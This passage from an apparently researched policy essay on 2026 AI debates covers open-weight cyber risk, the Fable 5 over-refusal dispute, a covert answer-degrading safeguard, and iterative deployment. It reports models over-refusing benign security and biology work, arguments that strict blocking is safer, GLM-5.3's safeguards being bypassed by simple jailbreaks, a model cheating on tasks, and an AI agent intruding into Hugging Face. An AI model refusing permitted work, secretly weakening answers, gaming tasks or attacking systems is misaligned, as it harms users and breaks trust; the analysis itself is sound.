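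In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated how long open models take to match the skills of closed ones. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, from beginner exercises to expert problems. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models on cyber tasks.

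AISI concluded from this that the two open models trailed by four to seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran few such simulations, and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

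An assessment of GLM-5.2 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports part of this estimate. It also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But neither comparison shows that open models had caught up with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the two closed models that made an unusually large jump in April. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump. When AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

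A risk assessment can therefore go out of date within months. Publishing a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would have added a lot of risk in January 2026 and very little in July, after people had downloaded GLM-5.2 itself. Publishing a model as capable as Mythos would still have added a lot of risk in July.

However, comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in danger. Ten open models in a row could each add a little and pass as low-risk, even though the tenth was far more dangerous than the first. Assessors can catch this by also comparing each new model with what people could do at a fixed date, such as the start of 2026.

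### What open weights are good for

Researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model. AISI itself uses them for some of its safety research. Weights also let scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn a hosted model. Some research needs a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated how people behave online, including abuse, which most closed models would have refused to write.

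Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own machines and keep confidential records there. Security teams have a similar reason to want open models. Hugging Face used one to defend itself after AI agents attacked it in July.

Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For ordinary work, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and 87 cents from V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). These savings help small companies and universities, but they also let criminals afford more attempts at an attack.

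The argument from national independence became much stronger in June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the shutdown raised doubts about relying on American AI. No government can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, but the company may still depend on a foreign developer, probably a Chinese one, for the next version. *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites an estimate by the American investment firm Menlo Ventures that Chinese models account for 89% of what businesses worldwide spend on open models.

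Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). If a few companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else's software will and won't do. Open weights let other people make different choices and reduce the danger that one fault will affect every product built on the same model. Open weights do little about concentration among AI chipmakers, because anyone who runs an open model still needs their chips.

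### Could other arrangements do the same job?

Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the dangers of publishing some very capable models could outweigh the benefits, and that labs could get many of those benefits in other ways. A lab could give selected researchers deeper access to a private model, pay outsiders who find faults in it, and share its profits. It could also give the public a say in how it develops and uses the model.

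This argument is convincing for much of the research. A vetted scientist can study a private model's internals if the lab provides the tools, and the lab can promise to keep old versions running. But the scientist still needs the lab's approval, and a lab may not want to approve a project that could embarrass it.

Without publishing a model's weights, a lab can still choose to lower its prices and can protect privacy to some extent. For example, it can promise by contract not to keep a hospital's records.

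They work least well for independence. A government that relies on a hosted model can use it only while the developer and the developer's government allow it, and the shutdown in June showed how quickly that can change. Giving the public a say could reduce a company's power over its users, but the company would have to accept decisions it disliked. Once the company has published the weights, the reduction in its power no longer depends on its agreement.

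The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when the model adds little risk and its users have good reason to fear losing access, and weakest when the model is dangerous and a lab could provide most of its benefits through hosted access.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models when it appeared in July, and reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On July 24, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with the open letter (Fortune, 2026). In *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*, Park counted more than 25 companies at the launch, including Meta, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

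OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 by August 2. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined to sign. Eight of the 11 launch partners of Project Glasswing, or their parent companies, signed in defense of open models and had also accepted early access to a restricted one.

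The signers argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, keep prices down and stop customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they replied that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models that are just as good. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because a closed model can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders don't notice.

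The argument about defenders makes sense for the many organisations that a restricted programme leaves out. But it assumes that defenders gain at least as much as attackers when both get the same model. In cybersecurity, that depends on how fast people fix the flaws the model finds, and maintainers still hadn't patched most of those Anthropic had reported to them. If a model finds flaws faster than people fix them, attackers may have the advantage for a while, even if every defender has a copy.

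Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the letter three days later in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He thought that banning legitimate American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals.

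Amodei instead supported keeping powerful chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the signers about competition and customers' control but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years.

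Amodei's testing proposal could restrict open models more than it first appears. A closed model might pass because its filters block dangerous requests. Testers would have to assume that users can remove an open model's safeguards, so they would judge it mainly by what it can do. With the same pass mark, a very capable open model might fail while an equally capable closed one passed. The proposal would still differ from a blanket ban, since Amodei would exempt weaker models and hopes that new training methods will make open ones safer. But the most capable open models might stay unpublished under either policy. He also accepts that the tests would need to be global, so the Chinese government would have to agree to them.

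### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai staged the release, holding back the weights for two weeks. This was more cautious than is usual for open-weight developers, but two weeks is much shorter than the usual 90-day period for fixing a single reported flaw.

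On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in most attempts but failed against Claude models with their protections switched on.

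Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview did so in 56. Kumari also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four of 100 tasks on a harder private test of Anthropic's, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in none.

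Anthropic's researchers also gave public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, to a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Because both flaws were already public, this result matters mainly for people who are slow to update their software.

These results change the answer that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is the most useful because attackers already had that model. GLM-5.3 completed tasks that GLM-5.2 had failed, so publishing it gave the public something new, though four successes in 100 is too few for a precise estimate. One of the 2024 assumptions had also weakened. Glasswing partners had used Mythos for months before GLM-5.3 appeared, but after August any attacker could use a model with a similar score for writing exploits.

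There is less evidence about actual harm. Anthropic ran its tests on isolated systems. Such tests can show what an attacker might do, but not how many attackers will try or how many defended networks will stop them. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. The added risk was probably no longer low by the autumn, at least for organisations that update slowly, but nobody can quantify it without records of real attacks.

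### The replies and the money behind them

Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said it wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies. It also said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training remains in a downloaded copy, and people can reverse it.

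Other tests support Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 is capable. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment that found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench, it trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular later saw the model succeed in multi-stage attacks, though it broke instructions in a separate test.

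On August 17, less than a month after OpenAI signed the letter, the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with cyber skills close to the best available. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, continued to call for more open American models.

Anthropic's critics have also attacked its motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics accused the company in July of protecting its closed-model business. In November, dozens of researchers and company founders signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accused Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They published it on the day Anthropic set the price for its public share sale, which raised $81.3 billion.

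Every party in the dispute stands to make or lose money from the outcome.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter and wants more open American models | Sells chips for running models, whoever developed them |
| Microsoft | Led the letter | Rents out computing power on which customers can run open models |
| Software companies such as Replit | Signed the letter | Build products on other companies' models, so cheap ones lower their costs |
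| Google and OpenAI | Signed after the launch | Earn money from closed models, but also want to keep developers as customers |
| Anthropic | Opposes a blanket ban and wants mandatory tests | Sells closed models, which open ones undercut on price |
| Z.ai | Publishes its weights | Sells hosted access to the same models, which free downloads help to advertise |

Fortune (2026) asked whether the signers' support for Chinese models was sincere. It may well be, but motives don't show who is right about the risk. GLM-5.3's open weights make claims about its risk easier to check. When Anthropic described Mythos, outsiders had to rely largely on the company and a few official testers. Anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the ExploitBench test, so outsiders could fairly easily expose an exaggeration by Anthropic. They can't repeat Anthropic's harder test because it is private.

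### Open weights, closed data

Other critics complain that open-weight developers publish too little, because most withhold their training data and code. People can read the source code of ordinary open-source software, but users of an open-weight model can alter it without knowing what it learned from or why it behaves as it does.

Kapoor and colleagues give two examples of research that needs a model's training data. To find out whether a model exaggerates a prejudice in that data or merely repeats it, a researcher has to compare the model's answers with the data. Researchers also need it to check whether the model's test scores are inflated because it was trained on the test questions.

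In 2023, developers of the major open models tended to disclose more than their closed rivals, but by 2025 some of the best-known open developers scored below Anthropic and OpenAI on the transparency index. Developers still gain goodwill from calling their models "open", even when they disclose less about them than closed companies do. The signers of the July letter compared open weights to open-source software and asked the government to invest in shared datasets, but didn't promise to publish their own.

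Open-weight developers have the same motives for withholding data as closed ones, including the fear of copyright claims. Safety is a weaker excuse for them, because a criminal who has the weights already has a working tool and gains little from a list of the books it learned from. Full data and training code could help a rival build a stronger model, so a developer might reasonably withhold some of its methods. It could still describe its sources or let outsiders search the data for test questions. Projects such as BLOOM show that developers can release much more than the weights.

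### What the law can still do after publication

A government can't recall published weights, but it can regulate some of the people who use them. A licence that forbids certain uses will influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but criminals will ignore it. A ban on business use has the same weakness, because it would keep GLM-5.3 out of hospitals and banks that might use it to defend themselves, while attackers would still have their copies.

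Laws against harmful acts apply regardless of who controls the model. Breaking into a computer is a crime whichever tool the intruder uses. These laws can deter people whom the police can identify and arrest, but they do little against a group working for a foreign government.

Companies that host models are easier to regulate. A law could require them to check who their customers are and watch for signs of an attack. It could also require download sites to remove versions altered for harmful purposes. Kapoor and colleagues think a similar approach could work for fake sexual images. They don't think governments can stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a laptop or phone, but they think authorities can act against versions made to produce such images and against sites that spread the images.

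Rules for hosts would cover a larger share of the people who use the full GLM-5.3 than of those who use smaller models, because few users of the full model own the hardware to run it. But Anthropic's researchers needed only the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to write the Chrome exploit.

Governments could also require companies that sell important software to fix serious flaws by a deadline. This would protect users who installed the fixes against attackers using any model, open or closed. The same deadline would be unreasonable for unpaid volunteers, who would need money and help with the repairs.

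## Do chatbots refuse too much?

A developer can enforce safeguards on a model it hosts, but those safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. The biggest over-refusal dispute of 2026, over Anthropic's Fable 5, was mostly about weakened answers rather than outright refusals.

### How a harmless request gets blocked

Sometimes the model itself refuses. During training, developers show it dangerous requests paired with refusals, and it learns to associate refusing with features of the text, some of them superficial. Violent words are common in dangerous requests, so a model may refuse to help a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). The developer can retrain the model, but that takes time and may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

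Many labs also filter requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that estimate how likely each one is to be harmful. The developer chooses how high the estimate must be to trigger the filter. A lower threshold catches more misuse, but also more innocent requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds such a filter. Staff write rules for what the classifier should catch and what it should allow, produce training examples from those rules, and train the classifier on them. They then deliberately set the boundary to also catch some requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic calls this extra area the safety margin. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, the system usually passes it to a weaker Claude model and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

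Whether a chatbot refuses a request can depend as much on account rules as on the request's wording. Anthropic gives approved security professionals looser filters, so a question blocked on one account can be answered on another. The company also keeps traffic from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find its filters' mistakes. If a lab suspends an account by mistake, the owner loses access even for harmless requests.

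### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when misuse is rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
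| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flagged requests, 95 are malicious, which is less than 1%. The filter correctly passes 99% of harmless requests, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the malicious requests it catches. If the developer cut the error rate for harmless requests to 0.1%, the filter would wrongly flag only about 1,000 of them, but fewer than 9% of flagged requests would be malicious.

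The filter blocks about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one it stops, but that doesn't prove it is too strict. It does more good than harm if the average misuse it prevents is over 105 times as bad as the average wrongful block. Help with a biological weapon would easily be that bad, while an offensive joke probably wouldn't. This comparison slightly overstates the filter's benefit, because a malicious user can rephrase a blocked request or try another model, in which case the block may not have prevented any harm.

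The average also doesn't show whose requests get blocked. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests concern computer security, including all the malicious ones, and the filter makes all its mistakes on those 20,000. It then blocks half of the harmless security requests and none of the other 980,000 requests. A lab could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate even if security researchers found its chatbot almost useless.

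### Whose work resembles misuse

Security researchers ask many of the questions an attacker would ask. When Fable 5 returned after its June suspension, Anthropic published the four categories that its security classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
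| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, responding to an attack, taking malicious software apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes within the safety margin |

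Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the activities it prohibits. It blocks them anyway because they help attackers much more. For the high-risk category, it says that a legitimate test differs from a crime in who does the work and with whose permission. A classifier given only the text of a request can't reliably detect either.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models, and security professionals noticed immediately. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains people in cybersecurity, told CSO that in his first tests the system diverted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Claude Opus 4.8. Another researcher complained that even asking for a code review set off the safeguards, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. These early anecdotes don't give an error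 rate, but much of the work Lee described falls into a category that Anthropic itself calls benign. Anthropic added a stricter filter before Fable 5's return, which made the problem worse for some programmers.

Biologists have a similar problem because they often have to work with dangerous materials to make useful products. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about those toxins could come from a drug company or a poisoner.

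A lab may also want to stop rivals from copying its model or using it to build a competing one, but academics who train language models ask many of the same questions as a rival's engineers.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built XSTest, an early benchmark for excessive refusal, in 2023. They wrote 250 safe questions of ten types, many containing alarming words or phrases, such as the question about killing a Python process. They also wrote 200 similar questions that a model should refuse. The test measures both how often a chatbot refuses safe questions and how often it answers unsafe ones, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail on the first set even though it passed on the second.

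Meta's Llama 2 model, with its default instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing those instructions cut the full refusals by more than half. A Mistral model without safety instructions answered nearly all the safe questions, but also some of the dangerous ones. Röttger and colleagues thought models refused safe questions mainly because they reacted too strongly to particular words.

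XSTest was small enough to write by hand, and newer models soon did well on it. For OR-Bench, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into requests that only sounded harmful, then used other models to discard any that were still dangerous. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 particularly hard ones, and they added 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. But because models also judged which prompts were safe, some refusals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable.

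Safety and over-refusal are strongly correlated across models, but a well-trained filter for a narrow subject can stop far more attacks with little effect on most users. In 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

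Fable 5's filters covered much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company no longer trusted a narrow filter on bioweapons, because the model had become better at real scientific tasks and well-resourced attackers might want its help. An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of a set of harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also reported that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it averages over all users, most of whom probably never ask about viruses or exploits.

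Independent tests showed more clearly how safeguards hinder specialists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered, which moved it from second place to 94th. The benchmark consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Fable 5's filters covered two of those subjects, and the drop in its score shows that they caught many ordinary science exam questions.

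The loss was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI systems that carry out tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did itself, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, roughly three times the share of sessions Anthropic had reported. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference in pass rates.

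Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is to a scientist who reads only its test scores. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family on biology tests because their safeguards make them refuse questions.

By August, Anthropic had retrained its biology filter and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. This implies that the company now considered most of what the first filter blocked safe enough to allow. It said the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research but didn't say how much the filter missed, so outsiders can't tell whether it provides less protection than the first.

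### The limits Fable 5's users couldn't see

Fable 5 notified users when its filters for security, biology, chemistry and distillation diverted a request. On June 9, launch day, readers of the model's 319-page system card found a paragraph about another safeguard, which operated without notifying users. It covered requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were the software for a model's initial training, the infrastructure for spreading that training over many machines, and AI chip design.

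Willison (2026) preserved the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a longer excerpt, which lists possible methods, including changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal calculations.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit. First, recent models could speed up the development of their successors, which the company considered dangerous. Second, its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it didn't want to help "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

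Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent only an average amount of traffic, the limit could affect around 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would make the share lower, but Anthropic didn't publish the actual figure.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the company "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolies. According to Futurism, Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted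 nobody else to do AI research.

Jeremy Howard, who had discussed the drawbacks of withholding GPT-2 in 2019, pointed out that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for frontier research. The frontier would keep advancing, and Anthropic would move further ahead of everyone else. His alternative, quoted in Fortune (2026), was for the lab with the best model to stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't necessarily slow AI down. Several rivals with access to the best model might soon overtake the lab that had abstained.

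Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that the limit would reduce help for people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic hadn't listed medical AI as a target. But if the safeguard had misclassified a medical project as frontier model development, the researchers would have received a worse answer and no warning.

Anthropic gave in the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told Fortune. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which the company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API developers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in a June 11 revision.

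Anthropic said it had hidden the limit because people can keep testing a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so a visible one has to be robust and takes time to build. With a hidden safeguard, the company said, it could launch sooner, target the safeguard more narrowly and wrongly flag very few requests. It warned that users might see more mistakes once the limit was visible. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to stop blocking this kind of work altogether.

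### Why hiding a limit is worse than refusing

When a chatbot openly refuses a request, the user knows that it hasn't helped. She can rephrase the question, complain that the chatbot is too restrictive, apply for wider access or use a competitor's product.

A hidden limit takes away those choices. An engineer who gets weak advice about a training run may think the model doesn't know any better or that his own idea is bad, and may spend weeks and a lot of computing power as a result. He also can't report a mistake he doesn't know about. He would complain about deception as well as restriction, even if Anthropic had every right to refuse him.

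It also affects people outside the targeted group. Anthropic estimated that 0.03% of traffic was affected, but users couldn't check which answers those were. SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, said at launch that Fable 5 was already filtering its work on running models efficiently. One of the safeguards was designed to be invisible, so outsiders had no easy way to find out how often it misfired, and only Anthropic could measure the low error rate it cited in its defence.

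Secrecy can make a filter harder to defeat, but here it gave the least protection against the well-funded rivals that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic had announced in the system card that the limit existed, so such a rival could have looked for it by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's. An academic with a small budget would probably have struggled to do the same.

### Why Hugging Face used an open model

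In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company needed to work out quickly what the agent had done. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Staff planned to use language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the team first tried to do its analysis with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

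The first account didn't name the blocked models, but a later report did. Hugging Face had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Hugging Face said it switched to GLM-5.2 because of the refusals. Running the model in-house also protected privacy, since the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in this account. Even so, it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

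The episode is strong evidence that filters can block defenders when they most need to act quickly. Anthropic's published categories class log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking these requests was a mistake by its own standard. The episode doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face gave no count of blocked requests, and its logs were full of real attack code, which makes them an unusually hard case for a filter. It also had the staff and hardware to switch models within hours, which many smaller companies lack.

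### The case for strict filters

Some people inconvenienced by chatbots' filters still support them. James Diggans is responsible for policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. TIME's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* quotes him on chatbots that refuse to say which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily. "It's frustrating," he said. "But I think it's the right thing to do."

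The argument for strict filters depends on wrongly allowing a request being much more harmful than wrongly blocking one. A wrongly blocked biologist loses time and may have to use a weaker model. Anthropic's own tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Such a person would try to pass as an ordinary researcher, so a filter that allowed every plausible scientific question would let many dangerous ones through.

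Anthropic also argues that strictness let it release the model sooner. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers could use the model in the meantime, and most biologists were no worse off because they still had the previous model. A source at a cybersecurity start-up defended the security filters similarly, saying that a company should block too many people at first and relax the limits later. An overly strict filter is easier to correct, because a lab can't take back help it has already given an attacker.

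The weakest part of this case is the evidence on how many attackers there are. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told TIME that people clearly want to carry out cyberattacks and do so, but that there is no comparable record for biological risks, according to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian version of the article. Without one, nobody can put a reliable number in the "malicious" row of the table. A lab that blocks most biology requests is therefore guarding against a very large harm of unknown probability, while other people bear much of the burden.

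This justifies a wide margin around designing viruses much better than around reading security logs. A log shows what an attacker has already done, so analyzing it gives a criminal little new power, while a delay can let an intruder stay in a company's systems. The case for a wide margin also doesn't justify blocking everyday medical questions for long. After the August update, Fable 5 could interpret lab results and give doctors more help with clinical tasks, but it still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

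### What appeals and verified accounts change

Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Checking who is asking can reduce wrongful blocks without letting more unverified users misuse the model, because it adds information that the text of a request doesn't contain. In the example of a million requests, suppose half of the 9,999 wrongly flagged ones came from people the lab could verify and exempt. The filter would then block about 5,000 harmless requests and still catch 95 malicious ones, provided no attacker got a verified account.

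Anthropic tells security professionals to apply to its Cyber Verification Program if its classifiers block their work. It gives malware analysis as an example of work the ordinary models may interrupt, although it had earlier classed something close to this as benign. Defenders may therefore need permission for work that Anthropic says it never meant to block. A similar Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

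Who remains blocked also depends on verification. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm an applicant's identity, which country's laws apply, and whether somebody might force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Individuals also need a paid plan. Batalis warned that a "legitimate" researcher is harder to define outside American institutions, so scientists elsewhere may struggle to qualify even when their work is just as safe.

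A user who appeals a wrongful block may get an answer later, and the lab can use the appeal to correct the filter for everyone. Anthropic asks users for such feedback and says that it, along with expert advice, led to later changes. But the lab judges complaints about its own filter, and people who give up or switch products never appear in its records.

Neither remedy is quick enough for an emergency. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its Cyber Verification Program, or ask for more information, within seven business days. A hospital that discovers an intruder can't wait that long. Before any attack, it needs to get an account approved and check that the account will accept real attack logs.

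## Are chatbots released before they are ready?

Labs find many of their chatbots' faults only after millions of people have started using them. By then a badly tested chatbot may have caused harm that the lab can't undo, whereas it can later loosen a filter that is too strict. OpenAI defends early release as a deliberate method, called iterative deployment, in which a lab releases successive models to the public so that it can see problems in use and fix them.

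### Learning from the public

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the case for early release. The company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world. If so, a lab could only practise for the jump and should treat each model with far more caution than its abilities seemed to need. OpenAI says it withheld GPT-2 for this reason. It now expects progress in many smaller steps, so it thinks the best way to make the next model safe is to study how people use and misuse the current one. It also argues that early release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

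OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. It says it might then test the model in closed settings, limit access to trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model itself.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote its report on GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting its history. He regarded the step-by-step release of GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment rather than excessive caution that OpenAI had outgrown. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that under the approach in the post, OpenAI would lean towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A lab rarely has evidence that strong before launch, because much of it comes from watching people use the model.

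Critics also object that iterative deployment turns users into test subjects without their consent. Patients in a drug trial are told the risks, consent to them and can leave, and an ethics board has reviewed the plan, whereas ChatGPT users accept terms of service and often don't know that the model has changed. The comparison is unfair to labs when the fault is trivial, such as a bad recipe, because fixing it doesn't require an ethics board, but it is much fairer when people ask a chatbot about suicide or medication.

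Critics also complain that each launch presses rivals to hurry, because a lab that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In April 2025, OpenAI made allowance for this pressure in its Preparedness Framework, which governs dangerous capabilities. The company can now relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, but its standards could still fall in response to a less careful rival.

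### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of this result would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller, so the lab can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

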